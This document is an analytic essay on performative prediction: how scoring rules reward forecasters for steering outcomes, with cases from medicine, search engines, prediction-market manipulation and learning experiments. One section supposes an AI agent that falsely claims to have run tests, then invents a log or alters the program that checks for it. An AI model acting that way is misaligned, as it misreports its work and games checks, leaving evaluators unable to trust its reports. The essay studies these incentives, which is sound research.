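The forecast that the newspaper prints might depend on where the system starts. If the system kept replacing its forecast with the chance that the last one produced, it would end up at 0.1 from any start below 0.6, and at 0.9 from any start above. But a system that tries to get the best possible score would favor some forecasts over others. The following table uses the formula to calculate the Brier loss for the three fixed points, the best forecast near the bottom of the range (rounded) and the best forecast overall.

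| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Of the three correct forecasts, 0.6 has the highest expected loss. The other two, which leave the bank either 90% likely to survive or 90% likely to suffer a run, have the same expected loss. If the system may also announce forecasts that it knows to be slightly wrong, its best choice is to declare a run certain, because in this formula a run is more likely after a forecast of 1 than calm is after a forecast of 0.

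### Why proper scores reward influence

The property that makes a strictly proper scoring rule reward honesty also gives a forecaster that can affect outcomes a reason to prefer some over others.

Let G(q) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the chance of the event is q, where higher scores are better. For the Brier loss, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This is the negative of the noise term from the last section, so it is highest when the outcome is certain.

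Other strictly proper scores behave similarly. Suppose the chance is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. A forecaster who doesn't know which should report 0.5, and its expected score is G(0.5). A forecaster who knows the chance could also report 0.5 for the same average score, but a strictly proper score gives it a higher expected score for reporting the true chance. The average of G(0.2) and G(0.8) is therefore higher than G(0.5). The same reasoning works for any two chances and any odds between them, so G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points.

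A strictly convex function on the interval from 0 to 1 is highest at one of the ends. A forecaster that could choose the probability of the event, and cared only about its score, would therefore make the event either certain or impossible. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule wouldn't remove this preference, because every such rule comes from a strictly convex G, by a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery's that Oesterheld and colleagues build on. Flattening G would make the forecaster indifferent between outcomes, but it would also remove the incentive to report the truth.

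In the supplier example, an agent that controls the paperwork scores best by making the delay certain or impossible and then honestly reporting the chance of it. A test of whether the agent says what it believes would find nothing wrong. Since guaranteeing a delay scores as well as guaranteeing an on-time delivery, an agent trained only on accuracy would have reason to take the easier route, which is usually to ruin the delivery.

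### How far the best-scoring report is from the truth

A forecaster that can influence events only through its report has to use the same number to state an event's probability and to change it. Oesterheld and colleagues study this case, assuming that the forecaster knows f and the designer of the score doesn't. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so the honest reports are the fixed points of f.

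With two outcomes, the expected score of a report p can be written as

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p),

where G′ is the slope of G. This is the height of the tangent to G at p, read off at the actual chance f(p). At the best report between 0 and 1, a small change in p makes no difference to the score. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, or how much the chance moves per unit change in the report. G′(p) is how much the forecaster gains from a higher chance, and the curvature G″(p) is how severe the penalty for misreporting is.

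For the Brier loss, the right side is f′(p)(p − 0.5). The biased coin from the last section has an influence of 0.2 and a best-scoring forecast of 0.833, so the error should be 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.067. This matches the overstatement found in that section.

The formula also shows why the best report is rarely a fixed point. The error is zero only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or G is level there. For the Brier loss, G is level only at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point. A fixed point can be suboptimal even when the forecaster's influence is weak. For every strictly proper score and every point between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction that dampens the forecast and has its only fixed point there, yet a different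 report scores better.

The error has an upper limit that depends on L, the largest influence the forecaster has anywhere. Under the Brier loss with two outcomes, the best-scoring report differs from the actual chance by at most L/2. If L is less than 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report is at most L/(2(1 − L)) away from it. For example, if L is 0.2, the error is at most 0.1 and the report is within 0.125 of the fixed point.

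In their simulations with two outcomes and a straight-line reaction, the worst errors reach this limit for any influence up to 0.5. With more influence, the errors shrink because almost any forecast then comes nearly true. Suppose the fixed point is 0.6 and the influence is 0.9. The best report is 1, which raises the actual chance to 0.96. The forecaster has moved the chance by 0.36, but its report is wrong by only 0.04. An evaluator who looked for manipulation by measuring forecast errors would see little sign of it here.

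They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions and obtained results for 948; the rest took too long to compute. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported and actual lists of probabilities. The average error was 0.100, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The strength of the influence correlated only moderately with the error (0.31), and the position of the fixed point mattered more. These are toy reactions, so the simulations don't show how large the errors would be in a real market or office, but they do show that sizeable errors can occur without a specially constructed case.

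### Scores designed to reduce the error

The error depends on the ratio of the slope of G to its curvature. With two outcomes, a designer can make this ratio as small as they like by choosing a G whose slope grows exponentially. If G′(p) = e^(kp), the curvature is k times the slope everywhere, so the error is f′(p)/k, which shrinks as k increases.

However, the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. To limit errors to 0.01 from a forecaster with an influence of up to 0.5, the designer needs k = 50. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score over 4,000 times as much when the chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. For an influence of up to 1, the ratio is about 17 million. Oesterheld and colleagues note that one can't sensibly pay a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI model trained on such a score might learn to predict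 well only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Such a score still makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. An exponential G increases over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the forecaster prefers the highest fixed point, which in the bank example is the 90% chance of a run. The mirror image of this score would favour the lowest. A designer who knows which outcome is better could use this preference, but would then be choosing the outcome through the score.

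This remedy is unavailable when a forecast has three or more possible outcomes, such as whether a delivery will arrive on time, late or not at all. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given amount of influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. When the influence is small, this error is at least proportional to it. Some training procedures lead to fixed points, but they work by stopping the forecaster from taking its influence into account, which a scoring rule alone doesn't do.

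### Forecasts that decide which action someone takes

A forecast can also affect events by persuading someone to choose one action over another. Suppose the evaluator has to hire one of two suppliers and asks an agent how likely each is to deliver on time. The actual chances are 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. She hires the supplier with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, since she never finds out how the other supplier would have done.

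She uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

- If the agent is honest, she hires the first supplier, and its expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.69.
- If the agent gives the first supplier a chance of 0.2 and is honest about the second, she hires the second, and its expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.56.

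So the agent scores better by understating how good the better supplier is, because the worse one is more predictable. The Brier loss creates the same incentive, with an expected loss of 0.19 for the lie and 0.25 for the truth.

The evaluator's belief about the delivery she ordered is exactly correct. Her mistake is in a conditional belief, a belief about what would happen if she took a given action. She thinks the first supplier would have had a 0.2 chance of delivering on time, and she will never collect the evidence that could correct her. An accuracy criterion based only on what actually happens would rate the agent's advice above honest advice, even though the agent's advice halved her chance of an on-time delivery.

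In 2010, Othman and Sandholm used an example with two actions and two outcomes to introduce a general impossibility result. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains, no symmetric scoring rule, such as the log or Brier score, can guarantee honest forecasts if the decision-maker always takes the action that the forecasts make look best. The theorem assumes a single forecaster, and zero-sum scoring of two or more forecasters avoids it.

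*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) groups this theorem with several others about forecasts where something besides accuracy is at stake. Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that a decision-maker can restore honesty by giving every action some chance of being chosen and correcting the scores for how likely each choice was. The evaluator must then sometimes hire the supplier she thinks is worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that, when forecasts drive the decision, a score can get an expert to report truthfully only the expected value of the recommended action. Similarly, in forecasting competitions where only the winner gets a prize, competitors gain by making their forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

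### Auditing the forecaster

If the score alone can't ensure honesty, an evaluator might add a penalty for lying. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models a forecaster that faces audits. An audit is more likely to expose a misreport the further the forecast is from the true chance p, and a forecaster that is caught receives a fixed penalty c.

He considers two kinds of influence. Under "drift", the chance moves part of the way towards the forecast, as when a forecast of inflation leads people to buy early and so pushes prices up. Under "reversion", an extreme forecast moves the chance towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. A forecaster gains by exaggerating under drift and by sounding less certain than they are under reversion.

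Under either kind, Chan proves that no penalty is large enough to make the true chance the best report with a strictly proper score, unless that chance is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is because a small lie increases the forecaster's score in proportion to its size, while the probability of exposure grows only with the square of its size. For a small enough lie, the gain is always larger than the expected penalty.

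For the Brier loss and drift, he gives the best report exactly (as long as the penalty is large enough for the formula to apply and the result lies between 0 and 1):

best report = p + α(2p − 1) / (qc + 2 − 4α).

Here α is the strength of the drift, and q sets how quickly the risk of exposure grows with the size of the misreport. The biased coin fits this formula with α = 0.2 and its fixed point, 0.75, as the honest report. With no penalty, the best report is 0.833, as before. If the probability of exposure equals the square of the misreport, a penalty of 1, equal to the worst possible Brier loss, lowers the best report to 0.781, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.755. With the penalty of 10, an audit would expose the misreport about once in 45,000 times.

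Audits can therefore make the lie small without removing it, which may be good enough for many purposes. Chan's way to remove it entirely is to keep the audits but give the forecaster the same reward whatever happens. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable outcome, and it reports the true chance to avoid the penalty. For a human expert, this would be a fixed salary with a punishment for misreporting.

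Chan doubts that the idea carries over to AI systems, because it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. In training, a developer could presumably subtract the penalty from the reward. His next requirement is harder to meet. The auditor must know something about p, since a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, but an evaluator who knew p would have little need of the forecast.

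An agent that both forecasts and acts creates a further problem for the auditor, who must decide whether p is the chance before or after the agent acts. If p is the chance beforehand, the audit penalises both the promise of a report and the warning about the supplier, as would a rule that credits only learning. If p is the chance afterwards, the audit barely penalises either. Chan raises a related difficulty about his own definition, which counts every departure from p as manipulation. An expert that will change the chance whatever it reports cannot avoid manipulating the world, and in that case he suggests asking which manipulation would benefit the user most.

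## Evidence from deployed predictions, trained models and AI agents

A prediction can change an outcome even if nobody wants it to. Evidence that predictions change outcomes is therefore different from evidence that a person or training process is changing them to make predictions more accurate. The first kind is easier to find, and much of it comes from medicine.

### Medical models that look better as patients do worse

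Doctors sometimes use a model's estimate of a patient's prospects to decide who gets a treatment. Before a hospital adopts such a model, it usually checks how well the model separates patients who do well from patients who don't. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

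van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model's AUC can rise because its use has harmed patients. In their hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. Unfortunately, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped and kept it for those it didn't.

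To see what happens to the scores, suppose that half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that the model predicts a survival chance of 0.6 for slow tumours and 0.4 for fast ones. Both predictions are correct if everyone gets radiotherapy. Without it, survival stays at 0.6 for slow tumours but drops to 0.2 for fast ones.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUC | Brier loss |
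|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Only patients with slow tumours | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

One in ten patients now dies who would otherwise have lived, yet both scores have improved. The AUC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The Brier loss falls even though the model is now wrong about fast tumours, because deaths in that group have become easier to predict. The model's miscalibration adds 0.04 to that group's loss, but the reduced variance in outcomes subtracts 0.08.

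A calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But if the developers retrain the model on the new data, it will become performatively stable. It will predict 20% survival for fast tumours, doctors will keep withholding the treatment, and later calibration checks will reveal no problem.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about calibration. If a model was well calibrated on the old data and is still well calibrated once doctors are using it, then it has changed no treatment that made a difference. A useful model has to lose its calibration, and so does a harmful one.

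The AUC is just as ambiguous. The researchers consider a simple setting in which a hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now decides by a single yes-or-no feature of each patient. There, a change in the AUC shows whether the model helped or harmed, but only to someone who knows the earlier policy and which patients now get the treatment.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
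|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row covers the radiotherapy example. The last row covers the hospital readmission model, so a hospital would be making a mistake if it withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen.

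The researchers also ran simulations with a range of treatment effects. Even without extreme assumptions, some models caused harm while their AUC rose, in some runs by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so they show that the problem can arise in plausible conditions, but not how many hospitals have it.

In these examples, the predictions affect outcomes through the doctors who act on them. Nothing is optimising for accuracy at that stage, because the developers fitted the model to old records and the doctors are trying to help their patients. Monitoring could change this, because a hospital that keeps models whose AUC holds up and drops those whose AUC falls is selecting for accuracy after the model has begun to affect the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think that the monitoring plans of American and European medical regulators focus mostly on predictive performance,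 which wouldn't protect patients from a model like the one in the radiotherapy example.

Evidence from real patients mostly concerns doctors' own predictions. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, an imaginary 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect a very poor recovery at best, and they withdraw life support after talking to his family. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, because Hans dies after the withdrawal whether or not he could have recovered.

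For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, 38 experts reviewed the records of 1,431 cardiac arrest patients who died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, about 60% of a group of 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation. The experts thought that 913 of the 1,431 (63.8%) would have had a chance of recovery if treatment had continued. This is a judgement about something nobody could observe, and the chance may have been small.

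*Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports evidence against self-fulfilling prognoses from a hospital that kept some patients on life support despite poor test results. Its researchers followed these patients over the long term and found no unexpected late recoveries, so they think such prognoses are unlikely under their procedure, which combines several kinds of neurological test and usually allows at least seven days of observation. This finding and the earlier evidence could both be right, since a careful procedure at one hospital may lead to fewer mistakes than doctors make in general. The patients who stayed on life support may also have differed from those who didn't, because the hospital took the wishes of patients and relatives into account.

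A fixed rule can preserve a mistake even after medicine has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body, if a model puts their chance of survival below 10%. Suppose the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure below that threshold. ECMO might later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital's data wouldn't show this because none of them would receive the treatment.

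### How far a search engine can move its users

Medical records rarely show what would have happened without the prediction. This is much easier to find out on a website, where researchers can randomly vary what different people see. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this method to measure the performative power of search engines, here meaning how much a search engine can change what people click by rearranging its results.

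They had in mind a legal case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and had put its own service in an eye-catching box. The company disputed the decision, including the Commission's data analysis, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2024.

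The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that changed the search results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the results alone, swap two of the top three, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. It never added anything. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. The extension recorded what the user clicked and some features of the page, such as whether it contained advertisements, but not the search itself. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 people, of which the researchers could use 45,625. Nearly all the clicks were on Google.

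The first ordinary result usually got 43% of the clicks. When the extension moved it to second place, its share fell to 24%, so almost half its clicks had depended on its position. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, which is well over half. Advertisements and boxes also had an effect. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, the box, the advertisements and a drop of one place together reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

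In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. If a search engine judged its ranking by whether people click on the top result, its ranking would seem right even if the third result were first. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. However, Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result got there, so Google's order also partly reflects what it has learned about what people want.

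The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants personally or by email. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a drop of two places, which makes the result more credible. The researchers treat their figures as a lower limit on Google's power because they tried only modest changes.

The experiment cleanly measures capability but not incentive, because the extension picked the arrangements at random and nothing was trying to predict clicks. The influence also didn't depend on anyone believing a forecast, since people clicked on what they saw first, whether from habit, trust in Google or lack of time.

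### Training methods that find the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning algorithm will use this kind of power to improve its score. They call a change in an algorithm's data "auto-induced distributional shift" if the algorithm causes it. An incentive to cause such a change is "hidden" if the algorithm learns as though the incentive weren't there, and "revealed" if it learns to act on the incentive.

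They built two simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around zero and the penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number becomes exactly zero at the next step.

A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the second number, but it removes all the noise from the first number one step later. If that noise is greater than 0.25, a learner that keeps making the bad prediction will have a lower total loss than one that predicts honestly. The forecaster in the biased coin example made the same tradeoff, accepting a larger gap to reduce the noise.

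With ordinary training, learners almost never made this trade-off. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error at that step. The benefit of a high second prediction comes a step later, on a different number, so gradient descent doesn't connect that benefit to the second prediction.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and compares their scores at regular intervals. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to have made the first number less noisy does well in the comparison, so the method copies it, although nothing in the learner's own training favoured that behaviour. Learners trained this way often steered, even though the loss function had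 not changed. They steered more when the population was large or the comparisons were frequent.

In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating earns one point more at the next. The researchers set the agent to care only about its immediate reward, so it should defect every time. Again, ordinary training mostly gave the intended result, while population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Results were similar when the researchers replaced population-based training with a different outer procedure that maximised total reward over several steps.

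Q-learning, an ordinary algorithm, also failed. It keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore the future. Because it tends to repeat its actions, most of its cooperative choices came just after other cooperative choices, and it credited the current choice with rewards that the previous one had caused. Designing a learner to be short-sighted therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

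Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit the next. In the two tests, this mostly reduced steering to about the level of ordinary training, though in the second test cooperation could still reach 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

It didn't work well in their third experiment, a simulated news site. The site's recommender tries to predict what each visitor will click and puts that kind of article at the top of the page. Seeing an article there makes that type of visitor more interested in its topic. Visitors who like the top article become more likely to return, and others gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.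 At the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

Of the evidence so far, this is the only case in which a process optimising for accuracy found steering as a way to achieve it. The researchers used toy environments and made sure that steering would improve accuracy, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders steer. They do show that a developer can't rule out steering by inspecting the loss function alone. They are also relevant to the hospital that keeps whichever models have the best AUC, since its manual selection resembles population-based training.

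### What would count as steering by an AI agent

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that were not supposed to influence their data. They point out that in most reinforcement learning, by contrast, agents are meant to change the world to get more reward. If part of an agent's reward depended on whether its statements turned out to be correct, and it received that reward after it had acted, it would have an incentive to make them correct. Ordinary training would reveal that incentive without an outer procedure.

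But the learners in these experiments don't make claims to anyone, so the experiments leave open how often an agent built on a language model will make a claim to an evaluator and then change the facts to fit it. Such an incident would need careful description, because several different things can look alike. Suppose an agent tells its evaluator that it has tested some code and saved a log of the results, when it has done neither. The evaluator then asks to see the log.

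- The agent could run the tests and save the real results. It has then made her belief that a log exists true, which is performative influence.
- It could write a log with invented results. A file now exists, but her belief that the agent has tested the code is still false.
- It could alter the program that checks for the log, so that the program reports success. This changes the record and makes none of her beliefs true.

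Only the first of the three cases would pass an honest check of whether a log of real test results exists, though all three could be called cover-ups. Even in the first case, the evaluator has a false belief about when the agent ran the tests. The agent could have produced the same file without deception by admitting its mistake and then running the tests.

An investigator classifying an incident would need to know what the agent claimed, whether the claim was true at the time, and what the agent did afterwards. Those facts would show how the agent influenced the evaluation, but not why. An agent that falsely claimed to have run tests, for example, might run them later simply because it noticed they were missing. Researchers could test for the motive by inserting a false claim into an agent's earlier output, giving the agent the means to make the claim true, and varying whether it expects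 anyone to check. If it made the claim true more often when it expected a check, and did so without mentioning the mistake, that would be good evidence that it acted to get a better evaluation.

### People paid for being right

Prediction markets show what some people do when they can profit from a correct prediction and also affect the outcome. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A trader makes money by being more accurate than the price.

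The Brier loss gives a forecaster no reason to prefer making an event certain over making it impossible, but a trader makes more money by causing whichever outcome the market considers less likely. A trader who causes an event after buying a contract on it gains $0.90 if the contract cost $0.10, but $0.10 if it cost $0.90.

An evaluator could create the same incentive by rewarding an agent for improving on her earlier forecast, with both forecasts scored on the final outcome. In the supplier example, the agent would receive credit for an improvement of 0.42, although her expected loss is only 0.12 lower than before the agent intervened.

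The clearest case of traders causing an outcome involves contracts on Polymarket, a large prediction market, about how Bitcoin's price moves over five minutes. MGR Online's *กลุ่มทุนลึกลับป่วน Polymarket ปั่นราคาบิทคอยน์ ฟันกำไร 8.2 ล้านดอลลาร์ ก่อนดีลระดมทุน 2 หมื่นล้าน* (2026), a Thai news report, describes findings by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University. Traders built up a position on Polymarket, then placed large orders on Binance, an exchange for Bitcoin itself, in the last few seconds before the contract closed. These orders moved Bitcoin's price by a fraction of a percent, which could be enough to reverse the contract's result. The traders might lose tens of thousands of dollars on Binance, but they won several times as much on Polymarket.

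The researchers identified 821 suspicious accounts that together made $8.2 million in profit over two months. Ordinary traders bore more than 93% of the losses. Even when market prices implied a 90% chance for one side, manipulation reversed the result in as many as a third of the affected periods. At that rate, a trader who paid $0.10 for the unlikely side would get back about $0.33 on average, before the cost of moving the price.

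As in the supplier example, the traders brought about the outcome themselves, without anyone else having to respond to a prediction. They wanted money and didn't care about accuracy for its own sake, but the market paid them for being right, so in practice it rewarded them for making their predictions come true.

Whether the traders changed the outcome or only the measurement depends on what the contract was about. If it was about Bitcoin's price at one moment, the traders really did change that price, and the result was correct. If it was meant to measure where Bitcoin was heading over five minutes, a jump in the last few seconds looks more like tampering with the measurement. On 7 August 2026, Polymarket began to settle its short-term contracts on an average price over time. Kalshi, a competitor, had used a 60-second average from the start. Traders can still move an average, but they have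 to keep the price up for longer, which costs more. The new rule protects the market by reducing traders' power over the outcome, but it doesn't change their incentive to influence it.

Other recent cases are less clear. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) lists several traders whom market operators caught that year. One was a special forces soldier who bet on the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Another was President Trump's teleprompter operator, who profited from knowing what the president was about to say. These look mainly like cases of inside information. The bets would have made the market more accurate by adding what the traders knew, however unfair that was.

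The former congressman George Santos bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address, and he could decide whether to go. His trades would look the same whether he had already made up his mind and was trading on inside information, or the bet gave him a reason to stay away and he was steering the outcome. An evaluator who has only an agent's predictions and their outcomes likewise can't tell whether the agent used what it already knew or steered.

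The fake poll in the title was a third kind of event. In August 2026 a 21-year-old published invented election polls under the name of a company that didn't exist, and several news organisations reported them as real. Some people suspected an attempt to manipulate prediction markets. False polls can move a market's price, and so its forecast, without changing how anyone votes. Anyone who expected the price to move could profit by buying before the polls came out and selling afterwards. But two people who knew about his Kalshi account told reporters that the company had found no bets by him on those races, and he said he had made none anywhere.

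Finally, someone can change the official result without changing the event. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution* describes a $7 million market from March 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Within about a day, the market's implied probability rose from 9% to 100%, and the contract paid out as "yes", although Ukraine hadn't agreed to the deal. When traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Users alleged that one large holder had cast enough votes to decide the result in its own favour. Polymarket admitted that the contract had resolved against expectations but refused refunds.

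An accuracy score based on the official result would have counted the "yes" traders as right. An evaluator could have caught the error by checking whether there was a deal. A similar check wouldn't help with the Bitcoin contracts, because the price really had moved.

### Capability, incentive and frequency

The search experiment and the Bitcoin trades are good evidence that people and companies can move outcomes they also predict, sometimes with small interventions. There is less evidence on whether incentives lead predictors to do this, but it suggests they do. Simple learners steered outcomes when the training method let them benefit from it, and traders did so when it was profitable.

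None of this evidence shows how often steering happens. Krueger and colleagues chose environments in which steering is rewarded, and van Amsterdam and colleagues chose the treatment effects in their simulations. MGR Online reports that Kalshi flags between 150 and 250 suspicious transactions a quarter, but that figure depends on the criteria Kalshi uses, and innocent trades can be flagged. Steering is also hard to count because it removes the errors that would normally expose a bad forecaster.

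van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a method that doesn't rely on errors. A hospital, or a group of hospitals, would give a prediction model to some doctors, chosen at random, and not to others, and then compare how their patients fare. If the patients of doctors with the model die more often, the model is doing harm, even if its predictions are excellent.

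## Whether a belief that causes its own truth deserves credit for accuracy

The trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend would judge a prediction model by how patients fare. A defender of the accuracy criterion could reply that whether patients live matters but is a separate question, and that an accurate belief is accurate however it became so. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, dispute this. In 2013 Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Selim Berker each published cases in which a person's belief affects what is true, so that she might gain accuracy by ignoring her evidence.

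In these puzzles, one person chooses a belief and that belief changes the world. An AI agent instead produces a belief in someone else, and it may also act. The puzzles are still useful because they leave out deception and conflicts of interest. If accuracy gained by changing the world deserves full credit when nobody is deceived, the accuracy criterion has a defensible basis.

### Promotion, Leap and Imps

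*The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein, 2017) discusses three of Greaves's cases. In each, x is somebody's degree of belief, from 0 to 1.

- **Promotion.** Alice's insecure boss is more likely to promote her if she lacks confidence, and she is too bad an actor to fake it. If she believes to degree x that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.
- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will make it, his chance is x.
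- **Imps.** Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each will come out to play with chance 1 − x/2, where x is her belief that there is a child in front of her.

In Promotion, 0.5 is the only belief that matches the chance it produces. It has the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.25, so the most accurate belief is also the sensible one.

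In Leap, every belief matches the chance it produces, but some beliefs score better than others. If Bob's credence that he will clear the chasm is x, his expected loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when he is certain either way. Certainty that he will fall is therefore as accurate as certainty that he will succeed, though he would presumably rather succeed.

Imps is the hard case. If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. If she can persuade herself that the child in front of her isn't there, all ten will come out for certain, and she can be certain of that too. Her loss on the visible child is (1 − x)². For each of the others, her best belief is the true chance, which leaves an expected loss of (x/2)(1 − x/2). Her total is therefore

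(1 − x)² + 10(x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

Konek and Levinstein reach the same formula. It rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so the less Emily believes what she sees, the better her expected score.

| Case | Expected loss at x = 0 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Leap | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Imps | 1 | 2.125 | 2.5 |

Greaves calls the offer an "epistemic bribe". Emily's expected loss is 1 if she accepts it by denying the visible child, and 0.25 for each child in the summerhouse if she believes the visible child is there. With four children in the summerhouse, her expected loss is exactly 1 whatever she believes. With five or more, denying the visible child gives her the lowest expected loss.

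### The argument for taking the bribe

Greaves's target is accuracy-first epistemology. On this view, the rules of rational belief have authority because following them is a good way to get accurate beliefs. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accuracy is the only basic good in believing.
2. The accuracy of a whole set of beliefs is a total or average, so a gain on some can make up for a loss on others.
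3. A rational believer adopts the set of beliefs with the best expected accuracy.
4. When she works out how accurate a set of beliefs would be, she should allow for the effects of adopting it.
5. Emily's expected loss is 1 if she denies that there is a child in front of her and 2.5 if she believes it.
6. So Emily should deny it.

Most people find the conclusion absurd. Konek and Levinstein take Greaves's lesson to be that accuracy-first epistemology can't capture our ordinary idea of rational belief. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise.

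Premise 4 is hard to reject, because ignoring the effects of one's choices is usually a mistake. Konek and Levinstein imagine someone deciding whether to turn on the oven. He reasons that whether he is going to eat tonight or go hungry, he is better off not paying for gas, so he never turns it on. He mistakenly treats the chance of dinner as fixed, just as a forecaster who relies on a strictly proper score treats the chance of the event as fixed.

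There are two main ways to allow for effects. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, writes them as

- evidential: the sum over states s of Cr(s | a) × U(s and a);
- causal: the sum over hypotheses k of Cr(k) × U(k and a).

Here a is the adoption of a set of beliefs, U is the resulting accuracy, and Cr gives the believer's current probabilities. Each k is a complete hypothesis about how the world depends on what she does. The evidential rule evaluates the beliefs by how accurate she should expect to be on learning that she has adopted them, while the causal rule evaluates them by how accurate adopting them would make her.

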